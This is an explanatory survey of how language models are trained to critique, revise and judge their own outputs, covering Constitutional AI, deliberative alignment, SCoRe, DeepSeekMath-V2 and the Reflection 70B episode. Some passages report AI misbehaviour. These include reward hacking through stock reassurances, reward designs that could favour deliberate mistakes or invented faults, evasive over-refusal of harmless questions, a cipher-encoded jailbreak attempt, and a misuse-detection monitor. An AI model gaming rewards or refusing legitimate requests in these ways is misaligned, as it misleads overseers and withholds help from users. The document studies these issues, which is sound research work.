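Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began with a model trained on human ratings to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers prompt it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. Its critique is that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then prompt it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking for the same reasons. The researchers pair the original request with the revised answer as training data, leaving out the critique and the principle.

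The researchers used 182,831 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. The answer to each request went through four rounds of criticism and revision, each using one of 16 principles drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts.

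The first revision usually removed most of the harm, while later ones changed little and could drift from the request. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks, and the next critique calls it perfect. The fourth critique objects that mentioning that theft is illegal may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggests a child, and the final revision no longer mentions the law. The principle for each critique is drawn at random from a set of 16, and one of them covers whether an answer suits young children, so drawing that principle probably caused the objection.

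Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers without criticising them first. A reward model trained on human judgements of harm rated small models' revisions as less harmful when a critique came first, but rated large models' revisions about the same either way. The critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still less harmful than the original answers. As in Self-Refine, much of the benefit seems to come from the revision itself, which here followed a clear instruction about what to remove. The researchers kept the critiques because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. However, a reward model for helpfulness gave the revised answers lower scores.

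### Preference labels from a model

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A judge, usually a pre-trained model with no further training, reads the conversation, one of 16 comparison principles and the two answers, marked A and B. The label comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two letters, scaled to add up to 1:

$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

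Suppose answer A explains why the model won't help with the neighbour's wifi and suggests asking for the password, while answer B only refuses. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.15, the label for A is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. A reward model trained on this label learns to assign a 75% probability to A being the better answer, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a reward gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Such graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

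The researchers also tried a judge that reasons step by step before choosing. After arguing for one answer, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and training on them pushed the model towards extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results. With this limit, an answer the judge had given a probability near 1 got a label of only 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4.

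The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. Reinforcement learning against this reward model produced the final assistant. The method replaced human labels for harm but kept them for helpfulness.

### The comparison with human feedback

Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message, and chose the better answer. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, the 52B models trained on AI labels were less harmful than the one trained on human labels for both qualities. They were also much less evasive. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the model trained on human labels replied that it could not respond, while a model trained on AI labels recommended any career she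 felt passionate about.

This was not a clean test of AI labels against human ones. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The workers who had labelled the older training data had no such instruction, and the researchers suspect that their labels rewarded evasion. The model trained on human feedback was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned. The experiment does show a practical advantage of written principles, because a developer who changes the standard can relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone. Later studies compared the two kinds of label more directly.

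Training a model on its own moral judgements can work, though it sounds circular, to the extent that the model recognises violations better than it avoids them. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the method to how the occultist Aleister Crowley broke himself of the word "I" by punishing himself every time he used it. This worked because he could easily tell when he had said it, even though he found it hard to stop. Similarly, the model in the wifi example recommended the app by default but recognised the problem when asked.

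### Four later versions

Other developers have applied written principles to personality, safety policy and open-ended writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company shaped Claude 3's personality, and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how its o1 model learned a safety policy. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model that judges its own answers during reinforcement learning. *Open Character Training* (2025), by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, comes with a complete set of code, data and models for training a personality.

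| Source | Judge during training | Guiding text | Data produced | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, ranking its own responses | A list of character traits | Rankings for a reward model | No published measurements |
| OpenAI | A reward model that sees the safety policy | Policy text for the type of request | Filtered reasoning and answers, then rewards | Resistance to misuse and unnecessary refusals |
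| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | K2, comparing its own responses in pairs | General, prohibitive and task-specific rubrics | Rewards | Benchmarks of the finished model |
| Maiya and colleagues | None | About ten statements per personality | Preference pairs, then self-descriptions and conversations | Persistence of the personality, coherence and general ability |

**Claude's character.** Anthropic trained Claude 3 on character traits written as first-person statements, including one about telling the truth instead of what people want to hear. For each trait, Claude writes messages a user might send, answers each one in several ways with the traits in view, and ranks the answers by how well they fit. This is close to the strict form of self-evaluation, because Claude supplies the prompts, the responses and the verdicts. People still choose the traits, and researchers check how each one changes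 the model's behaviour. The only evidence of success Anthropic offers is that many users found Claude 3 more engaging, which it thinks may be partly due to this training.

**Deliberative alignment.** Constitutional AI uses principles to produce the labels, but the trained model never sees the principles. OpenAI wanted its model to learn the text of its safety policy. It put the relevant part of the policy into the prompt, had a reasoning model think through a request and answer it, and then deleted the policy from the prompt. The reasoning still referred to the policy, so a model fine-tuned on these examples had to learn the rules to reproduce the reasoning. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the examples and later scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

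In one example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids help with wrongdoing, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 was also a new kind of model that reasoned at length before answering, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

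Researchers outside the company had to reconstruct the method. *STAR-1* (2025) notes that earlier work had published neither concrete policies nor datasets, so its researchers wrote policies for eight risk categories, drawing on the public usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used several open models as teachers and found that larger ones gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts. The quality of the data depends on the teacher model as well as the policy.

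**Kimi K2.** Moonshot used automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and coding, but creative writing and open-ended questions have no answer key. For these, K2 writes several responses and compares them in pairs using rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. Three core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone. Others forbid particular habits, such as opening with a compliment, and staff wrote more for specific kinds of task. K2 first learned to judge responses by training on existing preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from the automatically checked tasks. This gave the judge an outside check, which might also improve its judgement on the other tasks.

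The rewards enter a loss computed over K responses to the same prompt:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{old}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here r is a response's reward, r̄ is the average reward of the group, and τ controls how far the model may move from its previous version, π_old. The term in brackets is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ. If τ is 0.5 and a response scores 0.5 above the average, training aims to make it about 2.7 times (a factor of e) as probable. Only the difference from the group average counts, so if all the responses contain the same error, the one that best fits the rubrics still becomes more likely.

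The finished model won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where a model judges, compared with 72.8% for the best of the six rivals. In July 2025, it was the highest-ranked open model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Moonshot did not train a version without the self-critique reward, so neither result shows what the reward contributed.

In **Open Character Training**, Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personalities, such as humorous, loving and deliberately harmful. A teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts with the constitution in its context, and the student answers the same prompts without it. The student then trains on these pairs with DPO. The teacher's response is always the preferred one, so no model ranks the responses. Next, the student writes 10,000 responses to prompts about itself, such as a request for a biography of its character,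 and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. It then trains on these texts with supervised fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues call the biographies self-reflection, but the biographies describe a character and don't criticise any response.

This last step made the personality more persistent. In one test, the untrained model answered first and the trained model continued the conversation. A classifier then predicted which personality the trained model was meant to have. The classifier's F1 scores (1 is perfect) are below.

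| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference pairs and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

GLM 4.5 Air, acting as judge, also found the fully trained models more coherent than those trained only on preference pairs in 75% to 88% of comparisons. The same model had written the preferred responses, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity. The fully trained models had more training too, so testing whether writing about oneself has any special value would require a control trained on the same amount of other text in the right style.

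The paper reports that only the harmful personality noticeably reduced general ability. It lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4 to 53.9, probably because its constitution encourages misleading answers. But the loving personality and one devoted to human flourishing each lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by about seven points, well beyond the margin of error.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic's constitution had grown from a list of one-sentence principles into a long essay. Willison (2026) recounts that Richard Weiss, a user, first extracted a version of it from Claude Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic confirmed using it in training. The company published the full document, which is more than 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution's long explanations of the company's reasons as deliberate.

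An Anthropic research post gives some support for explaining reasons. Anthropic found that training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others helped. Combining the two seemed to work best. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also improved scores on alignment tests that looked nothing like this material.

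Publishing a constitution does not reveal how its text becomes training data or how the model will behave. The forum post *Character training induces motivation clarification* says that outsiders have never known the exact details of Anthropic's character training. Lambert, in slides for a course on learning from human feedback, calls a constitution an input to training, not a statement of final behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude may fall short of it, and says Anthropic will report the differences in documents such as the system cards that accompany new models.

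*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a short instruction that Anthropic adds after each of Claude's responses, asking it whether the conversation involves a harmful request, such as one that may break the company's usage policy. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The purpose is to detect misuse, not to make training data. The figures measure agreement with another model, so they can't reveal errors that both models share.

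### Vague words and conflicting principles

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the meaning of "harmful" to the judge. Another principle, used by Bai and colleagues, is to choose the response that sounds more like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say. For a question about wifi, which didn't exist in their lifetimes, the label depends on the judge's general impression of the two men. Drawing from 16 differently worded principles made the reward model more robust than using one. But different wording won't help if the judge misapplies "harmful" in the same way each time.

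More specific criteria leave less room for interpretation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses 7 to 20 criteria for each question, with weights from 5 for essential facts down to −1 or −2 for common mistakes. For a question about stones in the ureter, an essential criterion is that the response names a particular type of CT scan as the most sensitive test, which a judge can check without knowing much medicine.

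The rubrics describe some mistakes in the form "Does not mention ..." and give them a negative weight. A careless judge might mark such a criterion as met when a response does mention the point, and so subtract points from a response that avoided the mistake. The grading prompt in *MetaRubric* (2026) prevents this by specifying that "met" always means the described behaviour is present, even when it is bad.

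Principles can also conflict. Constitutional AI never asks the judge to weigh one against another, because each comparison uses a single principle. The number of principles on each side settles the conflict instead. Three of the 16 comparison principles warn against responses that sound preachy, over-reactive or condescending. Suppose the judge prefers a stern refusal to a mild one with a probability of 0.1 under these three and 0.6 under the other 13. The average label is then

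$$\frac{13 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.1}{16} = 0.51$$

and the reward model slightly favours sternness. With three more principles against preaching, the average would be 0.44 and the mild refusal would win. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and many are nearly the same, so these implicit weights were partly accidental. Moonshot leaves more to the model. Some of its rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its "internal priors", which makes the outcome harder to predict from the text.

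### Tone and substance

Tone is easier to judge than truth, and a model can learn to satisfy a principle through tone alone. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became too harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to harmful requests. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This is reward hacking, since the phrase presumably raised the score without making the answer less harmful. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

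Kimi K2's core rubrics are almost entirely about style. They reward concise answers, natural conversation and a neutral tone, but none of them tests whether the answer is true. (Moonshot used a separate judge to detect factual claims without support in the context.) The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. They reward a single clear recommendation, and the report describes a ban on phrases such as "I might be wrong". A judge that applied this ban would prefer a confident guess to an honest expression of doubt, but the two prohibitions printed in the report cover only compliments to the user and explanations of why the response is good.

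The prompts in *MetaRubric* address this problem by instructing the grader to require "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap" and to cite specific evidence for each decision. They also instruct a separate reference panel not to reward unsupported certainty. Such instructions can stop a judge from giving credit for style when it can check the content, but they can't supply facts that the judge lacks. Writing the correct answer into the rubric, as in the CT scan example, does supply them, but only if whoever writes the rubric knows the answer.

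## Training on the critique itself

Reflection-Tuning and Constitutional AI use a critique to improve the training data, but the student sees only the improved answer. A developer can instead train the student on the first answer, the critique and the improved answer together, so that it learns to check and correct its work while answering. The table shows one such training example. The problem and the two solutions are slightly reworded from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), and the critique is invented.

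| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | If n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, what remainder does (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) leave? |
| First attempt | Write n as 7k + 2. The product is (7k + 4)(7k + 6)(7k + 8), which leaves the same remainder as 4 × 6 × 8 = 192. The answer is 1. |
| Critique | The substitution is right, but the last step is wrong. 7 × 27 is 189, so 192 does not leave a remainder of 1. |
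| Correction | Since 8 leaves a remainder of 1, the product leaves the same remainder as 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. The answer is 3. |

If x is the instruction, y₀ the first attempt, c the critique and y₁ the correction, the supervised fine-tuning loss on this text (before averaging over tokens) has three parts:

$$-\log P(y_0 \mid x) \;-\; \log P(c \mid x, y_0) \;-\; \log P(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)$$

The second and third parts teach the student to find and repair the mistake, but the first part teaches it to make the mistake. A developer can set the loss weight of the first part's tokens to zero, as *Self-Instruct* did with the instruction, but the student will then encounter its own mistakes at answer time, not those in the data.

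### SelFee

Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *SelFee*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on 178,000 examples that included feedback on the answers. ChatGPT answered each instruction, wrote feedback on its answer and judged whether the answer needed revising. If it did, ChatGPT revised it and wrote new feedback, repeating these steps until it judged that no further changes were needed. The LLaMA models learned to produce the whole chain in one output.

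About 40% of the examples came from mathematics, coding and other collections with reference answers, and ChatGPT's prompt included the reference answer when it wrote the feedback. This probably made the feedback more accurate. But the student learns to imitate confident verdicts that were written with a reference answer available, and it has no reference answer when it responds to a user.

GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 questions relative to ChatGPT's. The 13B model did best when the researchers forced it to revise at least three times. A 7B model with at least three revisions scored 101.4, compared with 98.2 for a 13B model with no required revisions. Forcing ChatGPT to revise when it had judged revision unnecessary had made its answers worse, so the benefit for these models is a little surprising. GPT-4's preference for long answers could explain some of the benefit, since the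 evaluation did not control for length.

Ye and colleagues advised readers to treat the results with caution. Their model still did poorly at mathematics, reasoning, factual questions and coding, where catching errors should help most.

### Reflection 70B

The method became widely known in September 2024 under a borrowed name, "reflection tuning". Matt Shumer, chief executive of the writing-assistant company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model and credited its results to reflection tuning. VentureBeat's *Meet the new, most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024) reported that he had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and trained five versions in three weeks on synthetic data from a startup called Glaive.

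According to the makers' model card on Hugging Face, *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, the model reasons in a section marked as thinking, opens a section marked as reflection if it detects a mistake, and gives its final answer in a third section. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) describes a demonstration in which the model names Venus as the planet closest to the sun, reflects, and corrects its answer to Mercury.

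Li and colleagues' 2023 Reflection-Tuning method has no reflection step at answer time. Welsh's *Breaking Down Reflection Tuning* presents a discussion in which the engineer Rohan Pandey distinguishes this method from Shumer's. Both use a stronger model to enrich the training data, but only Shumer's puts marked reflections into the student's responses.

Independent testers soon doubted the announced scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, found that Reflection 70B scored the same on MMLU as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024). Shumer blamed a fault in uploading the weights and gave selected testers access to a private version. Artificial Analysis found this version's results impressive but below the announced scores,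 and could not verify which model it was testing. The Decoder reported that weights uploaded later did much worse than the private version.

Some users suspected that the private service was passing on answers from Anthropic's Claude, and one publicly accused Shumer of fraud. Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, denied running any other provider's model, but admitted he had been unable to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. Shumer apologised on 10 September, writing that he "got ahead of" himself.

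Chaudhary published a post-mortem about a month after the launch, along with the weights, training data and evaluation code. He attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an external service. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists both sets of results.

| Benchmark | Announced | Post-mortem |
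|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |

The small correction to the GSM8K score means six times as many wrong answers. Chaudhary also conceded that the team should have tested the model before launching it with such tall claims. Shumer acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, was not convinced by the post-mortem and pointed out that at least four scores had changed, although Chaudhary had said he reproduced all but two.

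The episode is a reason to distrust the announced scores, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to correct itself. A faulty upload or evaluation script would affect the scores of any training method in the same way. Even if the post-mortem's scores are accurate, they don't show that the reflections helped, because the same data also taught the model to reason step by step before answering. Testing the reflections would require a second model trained on the same reasoning with the corrections removed.

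### Why imitating corrections can fail

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published controlled tests of self-correction in September 2024, the month Reflection 70B launched. Gemini 1.5 Flash first solves a MATH problem. The researchers then tell it that there might be an error and ask it to correct the solution if necessary, using the same wording whether the first answer is right or wrong. The model does not write a separate critique, so it has to find any errors while rewriting.

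They built training data from the model's own attempts in two ways. STaR keeps only the cases in which the model corrected a wrong answer. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a separately written right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
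|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems, and the difference between them is the net effect of the second attempt. Without training, asking for a correction lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points, because it spoiled more than three right answers for every wrong one it fixed. Supervised fine-tuning mostly helped by making the model change its answers less. In the last row, the second attempt changed no outcomes.

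One cause is that the errors in the data differ from the errors the student makes. Pair-SFT trains on attempts collected before training started, and the student's own attempts change as it learns. During training, the student's accuracy at correcting the old attempts kept improving, but its accuracy at correcting its own new attempts got worse. Data written by a different model, as in SelFee, should have this problem from the start.

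The second cause is that the student can do well on the training data without learning to correct anything. It can learn to give its best answer on the first attempt and then repeat it with little or no change, which works as well as real correction on the training problems. Measurements of how much the text changed between attempts showed that the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

Training on fresh attempts solves only the first problem. When the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model always trains on its latest attempts, the first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

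### Rewarding the correction

The remedy, which Kumar and colleagues call SCoRe, is reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward r for a correct second attempt y₂, and a penalty keeps its first attempt y₁ close to what the original model would have written:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_2, y^*) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y_1 \mid x)\right)\right]$$

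Here y* is the known answer and β₂ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the model can't easily improve its first attempt, the best way to increase its reward is to change the second one.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second, α(r(y₂, y*) − r(y₁, y*)). A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With α = 2, chosen here for illustration, the totals before any penalty are as follows.

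| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also appears to reward making a mistake on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one scores higher than two right answers. The MATH results show no sign of deliberate mistakes, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

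On MATH, the accuracy of the model trained with SCoRe rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Across the 500 test problems, the model fixed 29 wrong answers, only about one in seven of its mistakes, and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, a coding test, the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained the same way rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

The paper's main result on MATH, a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, is relative to the untrained model, which lost 11.2 points when it corrected itself. A more demanding comparison is with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to answer in a single attempt, which scored 61.8%. Learning to correct added 2.6 points to that score but required writing a second solution. Correction still seems to be a good use of the extra computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent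 solutions gained 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for corrections gained 10.5.

The coding experiments also confirm that the choice of errors matters. Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, nearly matching SCoRe's 60.6%. But when each model had to revise its own programs, Pair-SFT lost 1.8 points and SCoRe gained 12.2.

All the training text in SCoRe comes from the model being trained, but the rewards depend on an outside check, either a known answer or a set of program tests. Kumar and colleagues trained the model to do only one round of correction, so later rounds may be less effective.

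Later reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, often appear to check themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) measured how often this changes the answer. Most of the reflections that followed a model's first candidate answer reaffirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These counts leave out any errors the models caught before reaching a first answer, so they don't show that checking before that point is useless.

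### Learning to criticise without correcting

Another way to avoid teaching the mistake is to put the flawed attempt in the prompt and train the student only on the critique. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) did this with 50,000 questions and answers from educational websites. More than half of the original answers may have been wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique c of each answer y to question x, and the student learned to maximise log P(c | x, y). In the tests, the student answered the question without writing a critique.

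Their comparison includes a student trained on the same teacher's fresh answers, a control that the Reflection-Tuning papers lack. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | DeepSeekMath 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
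| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the teacher's own answers by 3.5 to 11.8 points. Length explains little of this, because a model trained on shorter critiques, about as long as ordinary answers, still scored 55.2. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0, slightly more than training on GPT-4o's own answers. The method is still distillation, but the form of the teacher's text evidently matters. A model may learn more from a critique than from a solution because the critique explains why a step works or fails.

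Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, such as missed errors and objections to correct steps. Training on the critiques made the student better at mathematics but did not make it reliable at correcting its own work. When the researchers had it criticise and refine its answers, it overlooked real errors and rejected correct solutions, and it did worse than when it answered directly.

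*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with reinforcement learning. Training a model to verify its answers improved its problem-solving about as much as ordinary training did, and with more efficient reasoning, but training it to solve problems did not make it correspondingly better at verification. Training on both tasks improved both abilities more than training on problem-solving alone.

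### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

A reward based on the final answer does not work for mathematical proofs, because a proof can reach the right conclusion through faulty logic. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to write proofs and assess them. They had noticed that a model asked to do both in one response tended to declare its proof correct, even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

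They first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for predicting a score of s′ when the experts had given s. The verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the faults that justified it, so the researchers trained a meta-verifier, also on experts' scores, to check whether the reported faults existed. After they added the meta-verifier's assessment to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of its scores did not change.

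The proof writer then had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. Its reward, provided that the response had the required format, was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1 - |s' - s|\right) m$$

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. If m is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
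|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For a failed proof, the model earns 0.24 if it admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. A correct proof earns much more, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes. The reward does not require the model to know how confident it should be. If a proof is either right or completely wrong, claiming a score of 1 has the highest expected reward whether the chance of it being right is 60% or 99%.

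As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human labels with repeated automatic checks. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed any faults it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults received the lowest score from its analyses, and one with no confirmed faults received a 1. A flawed proof is therefore labelled correct in the data if the verifier misses its flaws every time. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

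The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's evaluation of its own proofs. The results required a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model first generated 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

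On problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. In a separate test with 32 attempts at each problem, the trained verifier judged the proofs that the model scored highest to be much better than average. But the verifier came from the same training process as the proof writer, so the two could share blind spots. The experiments also don't include a proof writer trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much of the success came from that reward and how much from having a good verifier.

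## Errors models make when judging their own work

Self-evaluation improves training data only if a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Models often fail at this in predictable ways. They overlook their own mistakes, favour their own text, judge answers partly by their order and length, and change correct answers. Researchers documented most of these errors in models from 2023 to 2025. Some are much smaller in recent reasoning models, but agents tested in 2026 still missed more than a third of their own wrong solutions.

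### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the value of a model's verdicts by how much they improve its output. A model m writes many responses to each question, and a verifier v scores them. A function w turns the scores into weights, for example 1 for responses to keep and 0 for the rest. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality, J:

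$$\text{gap}(m,v) = J\big(m[w(\hat{u}_v)]\big) - J(m)$$

Here û_v is the verifier's score, and m[w(û_v)] stands for the model's responses after weighting. In self-evaluation, m and v are the same model.

If responses are simply right or wrong and the judge accepts or rejects them, the gap for one question follows from the formula for selection. With p as the share of right responses, t as the share of right ones that the judge accepts and f as its false-positive rate,

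$$\text{gap} = p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The gap is zero if the judge accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often. It is also zero if the responses are all correct or all incorrect, because there is nothing to choose between. In the two invented examples used earlier to illustrate selection, the gap was 22 points in one and 1 point in the other. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gap by the model's distance from a perfect score.

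The experiments used base models (pre-trained, with no fine-tuning) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and sampled 128 responses per question. The table gives results, in percentage points, for Qwen2 on trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
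| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The models' verdicts on their own trivia answers were almost worthless at every model size. A model that has wrongly learned that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania will give that answer and then approve it, because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. Checking a finished Sudoku grid requires no knowledge beyond the rules, and the 72B model's verdicts raised its Sudoku accuracy from 9% to 26%. The smaller models gained nothing, probably because applying the rules still takes more reasoning than they could manage.

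Results on grade-school mathematics fell in between. The smallest models showed no positive gap under nearly all checking methods, while the relative gap of larger models grew with pre-training compute, provided they reasoned before giving a score. When Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because better models make subtler errors.

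Combining different kinds of checks also helped. For Qwen2 72B, three methods produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately, and requiring a response to pass all three produced a gap of 3.7 points.

### Missed mistakes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several promising self-correction results from early 2023 depended on using the known answers to decide when to stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without those answers. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

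| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds | With known answers deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
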